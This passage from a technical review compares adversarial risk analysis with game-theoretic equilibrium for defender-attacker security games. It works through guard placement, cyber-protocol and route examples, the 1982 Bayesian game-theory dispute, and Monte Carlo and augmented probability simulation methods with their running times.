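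The presence of an opponent accounted for about 66% of the variation in earnings. Whether the traveller allowed for him, including how the effect of doing so depended on the situation, accounted for less than 1%. On these figures, modelling an opponent raises her expected earnings only if the chance that he exists is above roughly 57%. The traveller could avoid choosing whether to model an opponent by giving some probability to there being none and updating it from the rewards she finds. Her model instead assumes that he exists, much as the marshals example assumes that some group is considering a hijacking.

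The simulation also gives the defender advantages she would not have against a real attacker, because every opponent is one of the two types in her model and she knows exactly how much damage he can do. The gain of 3 or 4 points therefore applies when her model of how he reasons is right and only its details are uncertain. The experiments on levels of reasoning suggest that a defender will seldom be so sure of how an attacker reasons.

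## Where the two approaches give different defences

The attacker's reasoning about the defender matters only if he has to guess what she has done. If he sees the defence before he acts, ARA and game theory give the same one, provided both start from the same uncertainty about the attacker.

### When the attacker sees the defence

Banks and colleagues prove this for the sequential game. Because the attacker sees her choice, the defender needs only the distributions U_A and P_A. Her forecast p_D(a | d) is the share of draws from them in which a is the best attack against d, and she chooses the defence that maximises

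Σ_a p_D(a | d) · ψ_D(d, a)

A game theorist would call each draw a type, τ_A, and the distribution behind the draws the prior, π(τ_A). If a*(d, τ_A) is that type's best attack against d, the Bayes-Nash defence maximises

Σ_τ π(τ_A) · ψ_D(d, a*(d, τ_A))

The two formulas group the same terms differently. Suppose the attacker has three possible types, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that under defence d the second type would attack an airport and the other two would attack a port. The game theorist averages the defender's utility over the three types. The ARA analyst first adds 0.5 and 0.2 to forecast an attack on the port with probability 0.7, then averages over the two targets. Both get 0.7 · ψ_D(d, port) + 0.3 · ψ_D(d, airport).

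The two approaches still differ in the prior, which both sides share in Harsanyi's model but which is the defender's own opinion in ARA. In a sequential game this doesn't change the recommended defence, because the attacker sees the defence before he responds and doesn't need to know the defender's opinion of him. Banks and colleagues therefore present ARA as a practical way to choose the types and the prior that a Bayesian game requires.

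### When he has to guess

In the simultaneous game, the attacker's best choice depends on his belief about the defence, π_A(d). Bayes-Nash equilibrium requires this belief to match the defender's actual strategy. In ARA, the analyst puts a distribution Π_A on the belief, based on what she knows. Two analysts using ARA can therefore agree about the attacker's values and abilities and still forecast different attacks.

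In the game with one guard and two targets, worth 3 and 1, equilibrium requires the attacker to believe that the guard is at target 1 with probability 0.75, and the equilibrium forecast of a strike there is 0.25. ARA gave forecasts of 0.75, 0.45 and almost 0, depending on where the defender stopped the regress. Even if she assumes that the attacker holds the equilibrium belief, ARA does not give her the equilibrium forecast, because at exactly 0.75 both targets are worth the same to him and his decision problem does not determine which one he strikes.

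The two approaches can also recommend different bids in auctions. In the book auction that Banks and colleagues describe, Daphne may think that Apollo calculates an equilibrium bid and choose her best bid against it. This gives the Bayes-Nash answer with two bidders but need not with three, because Daphne can expect the third bidder to bid high while believing that Apollo expects him to bid low. The common knowledge assumed in a Bayes-Nash equilibrium rules out this disagreement.

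A defence is dominated if another does at least as well against every attack and better against at least one. Banks and colleagues state that the ARA defence is never dominated if the defender's forecast, π_D(a), gives every attack a probability above zero. This is because the better defence would have a higher average under any such forecast. If she gives some attack zero probability, a defence that is worse only against that attack can tie for best, so ARA could choose a dominated defence.

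A related result lets her rule out attacks. Suppose that, for each defence she might use, the most that attack a could be worth to him is less than the least that attack a′ could be worth. Then a is never his best choice, and π_D(a) = 0. She can drop a, check whether any of her own defences is now dominated, and repeat until she can drop nothing more. Banks and colleagues offer this as ARA's version of iterated dominance, a standard procedure in game theory. In later rounds, however, she can use a defence she has dropped to rule out another of his attacks only if he also knows that she would never use that defence, and so knows something about her payoffs.

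In practice, dominance often rules out no choices. In the marshals case, deploying marshals is better if a hijacking is likely and worse if it is not, so neither defence dominates. The authority cannot rule out either choice by the attacker, because the values it considers possible for attacking and for staying at home overlap. In the two-target game, every choice is best against some choice by the opponent. Dominance therefore does not determine whether the defender should act on a forecast or use the equilibrium plan.

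### Acting on a forecast in the two-target game

Let q be the probability the defender assigns to a strike on target 1. Her expected loss is 1 − q if she guards target 1 and 3q if she guards target 2, so she should guard target 1 whenever q is above 0.25. The table gives her expected loss under three plans. In the last column, the attacker has worked out her plan and responds to it.

| Defender's plan | Strike on target 1 has probability 0.25 | Strike on target 1 has probability 0.5 | Attacker anticipates the plan |
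|---|---|---|---|
| Guard always at target 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Guard at target 1 with probability 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Guard always at target 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 |

If the defender forecasts a 0.5 probability of an attack on target 1, her best defence under ARA is to guard that target for certain. This cuts her expected loss from 0.75 to 0.5 if the forecast is right, but she loses 1 if the attacker anticipates it and strikes target 2. If the forecast is below 0.25, her best defence under ARA is to guard target 2 instead. At 0.2, this cuts her expected loss only from 0.75 to 0.6 if the forecast is right, and she loses 3 if the attacker anticipates it and strikes target 1.

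In any game, under a fixed forecast of the attack, the expected utility of a randomised plan is a weighted average of the expected utilities of the choices it mixes. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so some fixed choice is always at least as good, and randomising can match the best one only when several choices tie. The equilibrium plan instead caps the defender's expected loss whatever the attacker does, but it gives up any gain from knowing his habits.

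The equilibrium plan limits the defender's loss only because the two-target game is zero-sum. In other security games it limits the attacker's gain. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with one guard and three targets that are equally attractive to the attacker but differ in value to the defender. The equilibrium plan covers each target with probability 1/3. The plan that makes the defender's worst result as good as possible covers them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11.

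A proponent of ARA has several answers to the charge that a fixed defence is exploitable, one of which is that the forecast can include this danger. Suppose the defender thinks that with probability r the attacker will work out that the guard is at target 1 and strike target 2, and that otherwise he is equally likely to strike either. Her forecast probability of an attack on target 1 falls to 0.5(1 − r), and her expected loss with the guard there is 0.5 + 0.5r. This is lower than under the equilibrium plan as long as r is below 0.5. Above that, her forecast is under 0.25 and ARA moves the guard to target 2, so she loses 3 if the attacker anticipates the move and strikes target 1. Only a forecast of 0.25 stays correct once he knows how she uses it. Allowing for anticipation therefore makes her estimate of the risk more realistic but does not give her a plan that is safe from it.

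Another answer is that the attacker cannot anticipate a secret choice based on a secret forecast. This is persuasive when the defender decides only once, but weaker for a daily patrol, because an attacker who watches for a week will notice that the guard is always in the same place.

If the attacker can watch, ARA does better to model the watching. The defender then chooses the probability c of covering target 1, and her forecast of the attack depends on c. Suppose the attacker values target 2 at 1, and she thinks his value for target 1 is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 4. She still loses 3 from a successful strike on target 1 and 1 from a successful strike on target 2. He strikes target 1 only if its value to him times 1 − c is more than c. Her expected loss is lowest at c = 0.76, where she forecasts a strike on target 1 with probability 0.38 and loses 0.74 on average. ARA now recommends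 randomising, because her plan changes the forecast. This is again a sequential game, and a Bayesian game theorist would give the same advice.

The defender can also admit that she has no single forecast. Ríos Insua, Ruggeri and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness for Adversarial Risk Analysis*, set out a procedure for doing so:

1. Compute the equilibrium defence, then vary the attacker's utilities and probabilities over every value the defender considers possible. If the defence stays best, or nearly so, use it.
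2. Otherwise compute the ARA defence and vary the distributions behind the forecast in the same way.
3. If that defence is also unstable, gather more information.
4. When there is no more to be had, choose the defence with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the difference between what a defence achieves and what the best defence would have achieved.

The last step gives the defender a reason to randomise even when the attacker sees nothing. Suppose she can say only that q lies between 0.1 and 0.5 in the two-target game. If she always guards target 1, her regret could be as high as 0.6, because at q = 0.1 she loses 0.9 when she could have lost 0.3. If she always guards target 2, it could be as high as 1. Covering target 1 with probability 0.625 limits it to 0.375. If she can say nothing about q, the plan with the smallest maximum regret covers target 1 with probability 0.75, which is the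 equilibrium plan.

### Which method is more cautious

Proponents of ARA often argue that game theory gives overcautious advice. Banks and colleagues write that it generally finds pessimistic and expensive solutions because it assumes that the opponent will do the most damaging thing possible. Joshi and colleagues also list conservative solutions among game theory's limitations. Banks and colleagues' claim fits worst-case models better than equilibrium, in which the attacker pursues his own interests, and it fails in an example from ARA's own literature.

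Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games*, consider an organisation that chooses among ten security protocols, numbered 0 to 9. A hacker sees the choice and decides whether to attack. Level 0 costs €50,000, and each higher level costs €50,000 more than the one below. A successful attack destroys a business worth €7 million. The chance that an attack succeeds falls from 0.5 at level 0 to 0.1 at level 7, 0.05 at level 8 and 0.01 at level 9. The hacker gains €1.97 million if he succeeds and loses €530,000 if he fails. He likes risk, and his utility for a gain of x million euros is exp(e · x), with e = 1.

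With these numbers, an attack is worthwhile for the attacker when its chance of success is above 0.0625. He would attack an organisation at level 7 but not at level 8, so level 8 is the cheapest protocol that deters him and is the equilibrium defence.

Ekin and colleagues then drew 10,000 variations of the hacker, with e anywhere between 0 and 2 and slightly different estimates of his chances. Level 8 was the best defence in only 25% of them, level 9 in 42% and level 7 in 16%. The largest regret from keeping level 8 was 42.5% of the optimal expected utility. The best level varies almost entirely because of e. If e is above about 1.15, the hacker attacks even at level 8, and if it is below about 0.65, level 7 is enough to deter him.

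ARA treats e as equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, gives each of the attacker's success estimates a beta distribution, and recommends level 9. With these inputs, he would attack in about 40% of draws at level 8 and about 4% at level 9. The extra level costs €50,000, which is worthwhile if the probability of an attack at level 8 exceeds about 3%. The recommendation holds even without uncertainty about his attitude to risk. If the organisation knew that e was 1 and was unsure of his estimate for level 8 by about two percentage points, a quarter of the draws would still put that estimate above 0.0625. Ekin and colleagues made his estimates far more uncertain and again got level 9. They describe the ARA decision as the more conservative of the two because it is safer and more expensive.

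In the worked example from Ríos Insua and colleagues, the positions are reversed. An organisation can travel by a dangerous route, by the same route with protection that costs 50,000, or by a safe route that costs 100,000. The attacker sees its choice. An attack costs him 10,000, and on the protected route he expects it to bring in 9,390, so he would lose money on average. But the example assumes he is risk-seeking, so his expected utility is 1.001 if he attacks and 1 if he stays away. In equilibrium, he is certain to attack the protected route despite this tiny margin, so the organisation takes the safe route.

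When Ríos Insua and colleagues drew the attacker's values from ranges instead, his probability of attacking the protected route was 0.41. The organisation's expected utility was then −14.7 for the protected route, −20.1 for the safe route and −81.2 for the dangerous route without protection. The protected route is therefore the best choice under ARA, and it stays better than the safe route until the probability of an attack reaches about 0.62.

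So neither method is inherently more cautious. In both examples, the single estimates put the attacker close to indifference, and the equilibrium turns that into a confident prediction. ARA's forecast probability of attack lies between 0 and 1, so it is more cautious than an equilibrium that predicts no attack and less cautious than one that predicts a certain attack.

These examples are also little help in comparing ARA with game theory as a whole. Both games are sequential, so a game theorist who modelled several types of attacker, with the same distributions as ARA, would also recommend level 9 and the protected route. The equilibrium fails in these examples because it is computed from one set of estimates about an attacker whom the defender does not know well.

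ARA also did better in the stability tests. To test the equilibrium, Ríos Insua and colleagues drew the attacker's values 1,000 times from across their ranges. The equilibrium choice was the protected route in 45% of draws, the unprotected route in 24% and the safe route in 31%. To test ARA, they kept the ranges and changed only the shape of the distributions within them, and the protected route was best in all 100 trials. This second test would not reveal whether the ranges themselves were wrong.

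### The dispute of 1982

The disagreement about where forecasts should come from is older than ARA. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, argued that a modern subjective view of probability has substantial consequences for game theory. According to the summary in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, they held that no standard of Bayesian rationality determines which probabilities a player should assign to the others' moves. They treated whether the other players are rational, or think that she is, as a question of fact, on which she should use whatever evidence she has.

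Harsanyi (1982), in his comment on *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied that this discards the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. Game theory's solutions describe what rational action means under those conditions. He added that the theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they do not expect each other to be completely rational.

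The two-target game shows how much that information matters. An attacker can rationally strike target 1 if he expects the guard at target 2. He can expect a rational defender to guard target 2 if he thinks she expects a strike there, and she can expect that because a rational attacker strikes target 2 if he expects the guard at target 1. This circular reasoning can justify every choice on both sides. Assuming that both players are rational and expect each other to be rational therefore allows any forecast from 0 to 1, and arriving at 0.25 requires something more.

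In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Robert Aumann (1987) assumed it to be common knowledge that all players maximise expected utility and treat each other's actions like any other uncertainty. He also assumed that players' probabilities differ only because their information differs, which is the common prior assumption. The outcome must then be a correlated equilibrium, a generalisation of Nash equilibrium in which the players' choices may depend on related signals. The only correlated equilibrium of the two-target game is the mixed Nash equilibrium, so under these assumptions the forecast must be 0.25.

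The dispute therefore depends largely on whether the two sides share a prior. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls this assumption controversial and notes that Aumann's claim depends on it. Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, goes further and argues that correlated equilibrium does not necessarily follow from Bayesian rationality. If a government and a terrorist cell shared a prior, they would disagree only because they had seen different evidence, and would agree if they pooled it. Nothing in their histories makes that likely, so in security Kadane and Larkey have the stronger argument about what the defender must believe. Harsanyi's more modest point still holds, because ARA in its usual form assumes that the attacker maximises expected utility, and so uses the information he accused Kadane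 and Larkey of discarding.

In the same paper, Aumann interprets a random strategy as the other players' uncertainty about what someone will do, rather than as deliberate randomising. On this reading, the 0.75 in the two-target game is the probability the attacker gives to the guard being at target 1. The defender can put the guard in a fixed place as long as the attacker remains that unsure. Software such as ARMOR, which draws schedules at random, is useful because it keeps the attacker unsure however long he watches.

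Banks and colleagues also count Roger Myerson among the critics of the Bayesian approach. In a passage that Frahm quotes, Myerson describes game theory as an extension of decision theory, or its "essential logical fulfillment". He argues for solving both sides' problems together, but a joint solution needs one set of inputs that both sides accept. If the attacker is wrong about what the defender values, the joint solution is for a different game from the one he is playing.

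The exchange continued in *Management Science*. In 1983 *On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann* described the two approaches as "virtually first cousins" whose differences still matter to managers making real decisions. Another note, *Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior*, dealt with competitors who are only partly rational. In *Coherent Behavior in Games*, Nau and McCardle (1990) tried to reconcile the two approaches, starting from decision theory. They defined rational play through conditions on quantities that an outsider could observe and, at least in principle, enforce, and offered this as an answer to some of Kadane and Larkey's criticisms.

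### Equilibria that need less common knowledge

Game theorists have since relaxed the assumption that both sides know the same game, so comparing ARA with textbook Nash equilibrium understates what game theory can do.

Robust methods replace exact payoffs and probabilities with ranges and look for the plan with the best worst case. Ríos Insua and colleagues cite work by Kardes that applies this idea to counter-terrorism games. They also describe *Robust Adversarial Risk Analysis*, which does something similar for a level-k attacker who observes the defence imperfectly, through signals. The analyst sets bounds on the quantities that are hard to assess and computes the result under the worst combination. Bounds are easier for experts to give than full distributions, but planning for the worst case brings back the pessimism that ARA's proponents criticise.

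In a hypergame, the two sides can have different beliefs about which game they are playing. In *Bayesian hypergame approach to equilibrium stability and robustness in moving target defense*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) study defences that keep changing a system's configuration. In their model, the attacker has only a probability distribution over the possible configurations and thinks the defender is in the same position. The defender knows the true configuration and what the attacker believes. Zhang and colleagues look for a pair of plans in which each side responds optimally and sees the other act as it expected. Otherwise, a surprised attacker might realise that he has misunderstood the game and change his behaviour.

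They prove that a Stackelberg plan has this extra stability if a certain set of linear equations has a solution. The equations rescale the attacker's strikes by the ratio of his loss from coverage to the defender's gain from it, as Korzhyk and colleagues did when they showed that Stackelberg plans are often Nash plans. They also show that the defender's plan still holds if she is slightly wrong about the attacker's beliefs. The main difference from ARA is that in a hypergame she knows his beliefs, or nearly does, while in ARA she may be very unsure of them.

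*Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players* (2026) lets players differ in their attitudes to risk and revise how they evaluate it when they learn their own type. It also discusses whether risk aversion could reconcile beliefs that no common prior could have produced. If it could, some players whose beliefs seem incompatible would fit into an equilibrium.

Another relaxation lets the players' models be wrong. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each side responds optimally to the version of its model that best fits what it has observed, even if no version is correct. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (Hammar, 2024) applies this idea to a defender who learns about an intruder during the intrusion.

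The same idea explains why, in the two-target game, the defender who mixed three models of the attacker kept guarding target 1 while the attacker struck target 2 every time. Of her three models, the equilibrium-seeker fit best, and guarding target 1 was a best response to it. Striking target 2 was the attacker's best response to her guard, so neither side had a reason to change.

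## Computing the solution by simulation

An analyst can find the equilibrium of the two-target game with a few equations. This is rarely possible in ARA, because the forecast Pr(A* = a) usually has no formula. The marshals case was still easy to simulate because each imagined group had only two options and two possible outcomes, so the computer could find each group's best choice exactly with one short sum. The computation grows quickly when the two sides have many options or the outcome can take many values.

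### Why direct Monte Carlo becomes expensive

Ekin and colleagues count the random draws needed to solve the sequential game by direct Monte Carlo. For each defence, the defender draws J attackers and counts how often each attack is the best one, much as the authority did for the marshals. Unlike the authority, she must also estimate each attacker's expected utilities, so she simulates Q outcomes for every attack open to him and averages his utility over them. She then draws P attacks from the resulting forecast, simulates an outcome for each, and averages her own utility.

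With n_D defences and n_A attacks, the total number of draws is

n_D × [J × (n_A × Q + 2) + 2P]

The 2 in the round brackets is for the attacker's utility function and his outcome probabilities, and the 2P is for the P pairs of attack and outcome. If the defender knows the attacker's values, she needs only n_D × (n_A × Q + P) draws.

With 100 defences, 100 attacks, J = 10,000, Q = 100 and P = 1,000, the total is about 10 billion. Nearly all of those draws go on working out how each imagined attacker would respond to each defence. In a simultaneous game he cannot respond, so one forecast is enough. Counting in the same way gives

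J × (2 × n_A × Q + 3) + 2P × n_D

Each simulated outcome now also needs a defence drawn from the attacker's belief about the defender, and the 3 includes the draw of that belief. With the same numbers, the total falls to about 200 million.

Even so, direct Monte Carlo wastes draws by using as many on hopeless defences as on promising ones. It also needs many draws when the best defences have similar expected utilities. The error in an average falls with the square root of the number of draws, so distinguishing two defences whose expected utilities are half as far apart takes four times as many. If the decision is continuous, such as how much to spend, the analyst has to replace it with a grid, and a finer grid needs more draws because it has more points and smaller differences in expected utility between them.

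### Making the best defence the most probable one

Augmented probability simulation (APS) replaces the search through the defences with sampling. Concha Bielza, Peter Müller and David Ríos Insua introduced it in 1999 for decisions without an opponent, and Ekin and colleagues adapted it to games. APS treats the defender's own choice as if it were random. It gives every combination of defence, attack and outcome a probability proportional to its utility times its chance of happening:

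f(d, a, s) ∝ u_D(d, s) · p_D(s | d, a) · π_D(a)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and f is the augmented distribution. Adding up f over all attacks and outcomes gives the probability of each defence:

f(d) ∝ Σ_a π_D(a) · ψ_D(d, a)

The right-hand side is the expected utility of d, so the defence with the highest expected utility also has the highest probability. These probabilities are only a way to compute the solution and do not mean that the defender should choose at random.

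Suppose a warehouse owner can install a lock, install an alarm or hire a guard, and forecasts an attempted theft with probability 0.8 (an invented figure).

| Defence | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Utility without a theft | Utility after a theft | Expected utility | Probability under f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | 1 | 16 | 6 | 8 | 0.27 |
| Alarm | 0.25 | 14 | 4 | 12 | 0.40 |
| Guard | 0.125 | 11 | 1 | 10 | 0.33 |

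With the lock, the chance of a theft is 0.8, so the expected utility is 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 6 = 8. The three expected utilities add up to 30, which gives the alarm a probability of 12/30 = 0.40.

### Sampling without computing the averages

Filling in the last column required the expected utilities, which the analyst is trying to avoid computing. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard method in statistics, draws samples from f without computing them. It builds a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before. In the warehouse problem, a state consists of a defence, an attack and an outcome. At each step the computer does the following.

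1. It proposes a new defence d′, for example a neighbour of the current one on the list.
2. It draws an attack a′ from the forecast and an outcome s′ from p_D(s | d′, a′).
3. It moves to the new state with probability α = min{1, u_D(d′, s′) / u_D(d, s)}. Otherwise it stays where it is and counts the current state again.

The general Metropolis-Hastings rule compares f at the two states and corrects for how likely the computer was to propose each of them. Since the computer draws the attack and the outcome from their own probabilities, those probabilities cancel. Only the utilities remain if the proposals are symmetric, meaning that a step from d to d′ is as likely as a step back. Otherwise, the ratio of the probabilities of these two steps stays in the formula.

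Suppose the current state is the lock with no theft, worth 16, and the computer proposes the alarm. If it draws no theft, the new state is worth 14 and the computer accepts it with probability 14/16 = 0.875. If it draws a theft, the new state is worth 4 and the acceptance probability is 4/16 = 0.25. From a state worth 4, it would always accept one worth 14. The chain therefore stays longer in states with high utility, and it spends the most steps at the defence that most often leads to them. In the long run, 40% of the steps are at the alarm.

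The computer discards the early steps, which still depend on the starting point, then counts how often each defence appears and reports the most frequent. If the draws were independent, the alarm's lead over the guard would reach two standard errors after about 650 draws. Successive steps of a chain resemble one another, so the chain has to be longer.

### An inner chain and an outer chain

Each step of the defender's chain requires an attack. In the version for sequential games, a second chain finds one by solving the attacker's problem. For the proposed defence, the computer draws one attacker and runs the second chain over his attacks and their outcomes, with the acceptance ratio u_A(a′, s′) / u_A(a, s). The most frequent attack in this second chain is his best one, and it is a single draw from the forecast p_D(a | d). The defender's chain uses that attack for one step, and the computer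 draws a new attacker for the next.

With N outer steps and M inner steps, Ekin and colleagues count

N × (2M + 5) + 2M + 4

draws. Each inner step needs a proposed attack and an outcome, which accounts for the 2M. The 5 covers the proposed defence, the attacker's utilities and probabilities, the outcome that starts the inner chain, and the defender's own outcome. The remaining terms set up the outer chain. If the defender knows the attacker's values, the count is N × (2M + 3) + 2M + 2.

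These formulas don't include n_D or n_A, and Ekin and colleagues conclude that APS suits problems with many options. With N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, the count is about 20 million whether the attacker has ten options or ten thousand. But this assumes N and M stay fixed, and a chain needs more steps to explore a longer list.

### When the options are nearly equal

The convergence results for APS assume that every utility is positive. An analyst can always meet this condition by adding a constant, which doesn't change anyone's preferences. Camacho and colleagues add 2,616 to the defender's utilities in a disinformation example. But adding a constant flattens the distribution. Adding 100 to all the utilities in the warehouse problem gives expected utilities of 108, 112 and 110, and probabilities of 0.327, 0.339 and 0.333. The alarm's lead would then reach two standard errors only after about 73,000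 independent draws.

The remedy is to sample from a distribution proportional to the expected utility raised to a power H. At each step, the computer draws H separate pairs of attack and outcome for the proposed defence and accepts it with probability

α = min{1, Π_t u_D(d′, s′_t) / u_D(d, s_t)}

where Π_t means the product over the H copies. In the original warehouse problem, a power of 10 raises the alarm's probability from 0.40 to 0.85. After the addition of 100, the same power only roughly restores the original probabilities, so the constant has made each step about ten times as expensive.

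The attacker's chain can have the same problem. One imagined group in the marshals case valued a successful hijacking at 70, a failed one at 0 and staying at home at 30, and put its chance of success at 0.35. If the analyst adds 10 to make the values positive, an attempt has an expected value of 34.5 and staying at home 40, so staying at home has a probability of only 0.54 in the inner chain. In about 23% of runs of 100 independent draws, the attempt would be the more frequent choice, and the simulation would record an attack by a group that would have stayed at home. Such mistakes tend to pull the forecast towards even odds. Raising the expected values to the power of 20 increases the probability of staying at home to 0.95. For a problem this small, though, computing the exact sum is better than using any chain.

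A high power makes it hard for the chain to leave a fairly good defence and find a better one further along the list. Ekin and colleagues therefore raise the power gradually as the chain runs, an idea taken from simulated annealing, which searches widely at first and more narrowly later. They used this method to confirm the best choices in the ten-protocol example, where levels 8 and 9 have very similar expected utilities.

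They acknowledge that finding the exact best option may not matter when the expected utilities are so close, but reply that the flat region can be large and that the histogram of sampled defences shows the defender, without extra computation, which alternatives are nearly as good. She could then pick one that is more robust in practice. However, the histogram comes from a single forecast, so it does not show which defences would still do well if she had misjudged the attacker. Direct Monte Carlo also gives an expected utility for every defence.

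### The algorithm for a simultaneous game

Camacho and colleagues extend APS to games in which the attacker cannot see the defence. Their single-stage algorithm takes these inputs:

- the defender's utility u_D and outcome probabilities p_D(s | d, a)
- her distributions U_A, P_A and Π_A for the attacker
- the lengths of the two chains, N and M, and a rule for proposing new options in each

The attacker has to guess the defence, so his augmented distribution includes it as another uncertain quantity:

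f_A(a, d, s) ∝ u_A(a, s) · p_A(s | d, a) · π_A(d)

The computation then runs as follows.

1. Draw one attacker: a utility function u_A, outcome probabilities p_A and a belief π_A.
2. Run his chain for M steps. At each step, propose an attack, draw a defence from π_A and an outcome from p_A, and accept or reject using the ratio of his utilities.
3. Discard the early steps and record his most frequent attack, which is one draw from the forecast π_D(a).
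4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there are enough attacks to represent the forecast.
5. Run the defender's chain for N steps, as in the warehouse problem, taking the attacks from step 4.
6. Discard the early steps and report her most frequent defence.

The forecast does not depend on the defence, so the same stored attacks can be used for every defence that the outer chain proposes. The paper's pseudocode for the attacker's chain mistakenly uses the defender's utility and proposal rule in the acceptance step. The derivation shows that both should be the attacker's.

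Camacho and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to the ARA defence under four conditions.

- All utilities are positive, and they vary continuously with the decision and the outcome.
- Each side's set of options is compact, which for a range of numbers means that it is bounded and includes its endpoints.
- The outcome probabilities are positive and vary continuously with the decisions.
- The proposal rules can reach every option.

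With a finite list of options, the continuity and compactness conditions hold automatically. The proof also requires a consistent estimate of the most probable defence, meaning one that approaches the true value as the sample grows. For a finite list, counting how often each option appears in the sample is enough. If the decision is continuous, exact values are unlikely to recur often, so the analyst has to estimate a smooth curve from the samples and find its peak.

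These conditions guarantee that the chain eventually converges, but not within any particular number of steps. Analysts therefore run several chains from different starting points and check whether they agree. For games in which the attacker's values are known, Ekin and colleagues show that the chain approaches its target at a geometric rate, so the remaining distance shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at each step. That proportion depends on the ratio of the smallest utility to the largest. In the warehouse problem this ratio is 1/16, and adding 100 to every utility raises it to 101/116. Adding a constant therefore speeds up the guaranteed convergence but makes the peak harder to see.

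Ekin and colleagues contrast the geometric rate with Monte Carlo, whose error falls only with the square root of the number of draws. But the geometric rate measures how quickly the chain approaches its target distribution. Once the chain has reached that distribution, the frequency of each defence is still a sample estimate, and its error also falls with the square root of the number of steps.

The algorithm covers only one defender and one attacker. It assumes that the attacker maximises expected utility and treats the defender as a player who does not reason about him, which makes her a level-2 thinker. Camacho and colleagues note that the scheme extends to higher levels, but each further level needs another layer of simulation to produce π_A. APS still requires the defender to supply all three distributions about the attacker. Their paper does not test the single-stage algorithm on its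 own, since its only numerical example is a disinformation campaign with several decisions on each side. The best evidence on running times comes from a sequential game.

### How the running times compare

Ekin and colleagues timed both methods on a game in which each side chooses what share of its resources to spend on defending or attacking a server. The outcome is the proportion of the server's value that the defender loses. The share can be any number from 0 to 1, so each side has 11 options at a precision of 0.1 and 101 at a precision of 0.01. For each method, they increased the number of samples until 90% of repeated runs gave the correct defence, which they had found with a very large Monte Carlo run. They ran the tests on a 16-core server.

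| Precision | Method | Outer samples | Inner samples | Outer power | Inner power | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Monte Carlo | 1,000 | 100 | – | – | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | APS | 60 | 100 | 900 | 20 | 0.240 |
| 0.01 | Monte Carlo | 717,000 | 100 | – | – | 13.479 |
| 0.01 | APS | 300 | 100 | 6,000 | 100 | 2.461 |

For Monte Carlo, the samples are the P and Q of the formulas, and for APS they are N and M. Monte Carlo was much faster than APS on the coarse grid but more than five times slower on the fine one. At a precision of 0.001, Monte Carlo gave no stable answer even with 10 million outer and 100,000 inner samples, which is about 110 billion draws on a grid of 1,001 options for each side. Ekin and colleagues give no time for APS at this precision. Their test would also be hard to apply there, because it uses Monte Carlo to find the correct answer.

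*Augmented probability simulation methods for sequential games* (Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the paper, states more generally in its abstract that existing simulation methods may be unable to solve games with continuous decisions to the precision the analyst wants.

The table also shows that APS needs more computation when there are more options. On the finer grid, it needed five times as many outer steps, and both powers were between five and seven times higher. The formula for its sample count gives about 12,000 draws on the coarse grid and 61,000 on the fine one, but it counts only one outcome per step. Including the extra copies that the powers require, the totals are up to about 180,000 and 4.9 million. The Monte Carlo totals are 23,100 and 73 million, so APS still scales much better.

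It is less clear how much the extra precision helps the defender. Ekin and colleagues describe her expected utility in this game as flat but do not report how much of it she would lose by using the coarse grid. If the loss is small, Monte Carlo on 11 options is the sensible choice.

The comparison also applies to equilibrium rather than ARA, because the defender in this test knows the attacker's values. In ARA, raising the defender's distribution to the power H means drawing H attacks as well as H outcomes at each step. If the attacker sees the defence, each attack needs its own inner chain. With the settings for a precision of 0.01, the outer chain would need 300 × 6,000 = 1.8 million inner chains of about 10,000 draws each, or 18 billion draws, compared with about 10 billion for direct Monte Carlo with 10,000 attackers for each defence.

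Ekin and colleagues avoid this in their ARA examples, the ten protocols and a denial-of-service attack, by combining the methods. They first estimate the forecast for each defence by solving each of many imagined attackers' decision problems and counting their choices. The defender's chain then draws attacks from these forecasts. This works when she has few enough defences to go through one by one. In a simultaneous game she needs only one forecast, so the problem does not arise.

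### Other ways to handle many options

Ekin and colleagues also describe a version of APS that uses Gibbs sampling. The computer updates one quantity at a time, drawing it from its exact distribution given the others, instead of proposing a whole new state that may be rejected. This tends to converge faster, but it requires deriving those distributions first, which is not always possible. For continuous decisions, they suggest using Monte Carlo to find the promising region and APS to search within it.

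A different approach keeps direct simulation but spends the draws more carefully. El-Amine (2019), in *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models*, adapts a method called optimal computing budget allocation. The computer first gives every defence a few simulation runs. It then gives more runs to defences whose average is close to the leader's or whose results vary a lot. For two defences i and j that are behind the leader, the rule is

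N_i / N_j = [(σ_i / δ_i) / (σ_j / δ_j)]²

where N is the number of runs, σ is the standard deviation of the defender's utility and δ is the gap between the defence's average and the leader's. The leader b receives σ_b · √(Σ_i N_i² / σ_i²) runs, where the sum covers the other defences. In the warehouse problem, the alarm would get 49% of the runs, the guard 35% and the lock 16%. An equal split would give a third of the runs to the lock, which is clearly the worst option. El-Amine uses the same rule twice, for the defender's problem and for that of each imagined attacker.

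The test was a version of the Colonel Blotto game, a classic model in which two commanders divide their forces among several battlefields. The attacker sees the defender's deployment but does not know how much he values each battlefield. Both divide their forces in steps of a tenth. El-Amine chose utilities with convenient formulas so that there was an exact solution to check the simulation against.

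| Battlefields | Options for each side | Calculations by full enumeration | Exact solution with the formulas | Budget allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | Over 1 million | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| 3 | 66 | Over 4 billion | 9 minutes | 24 minutes |
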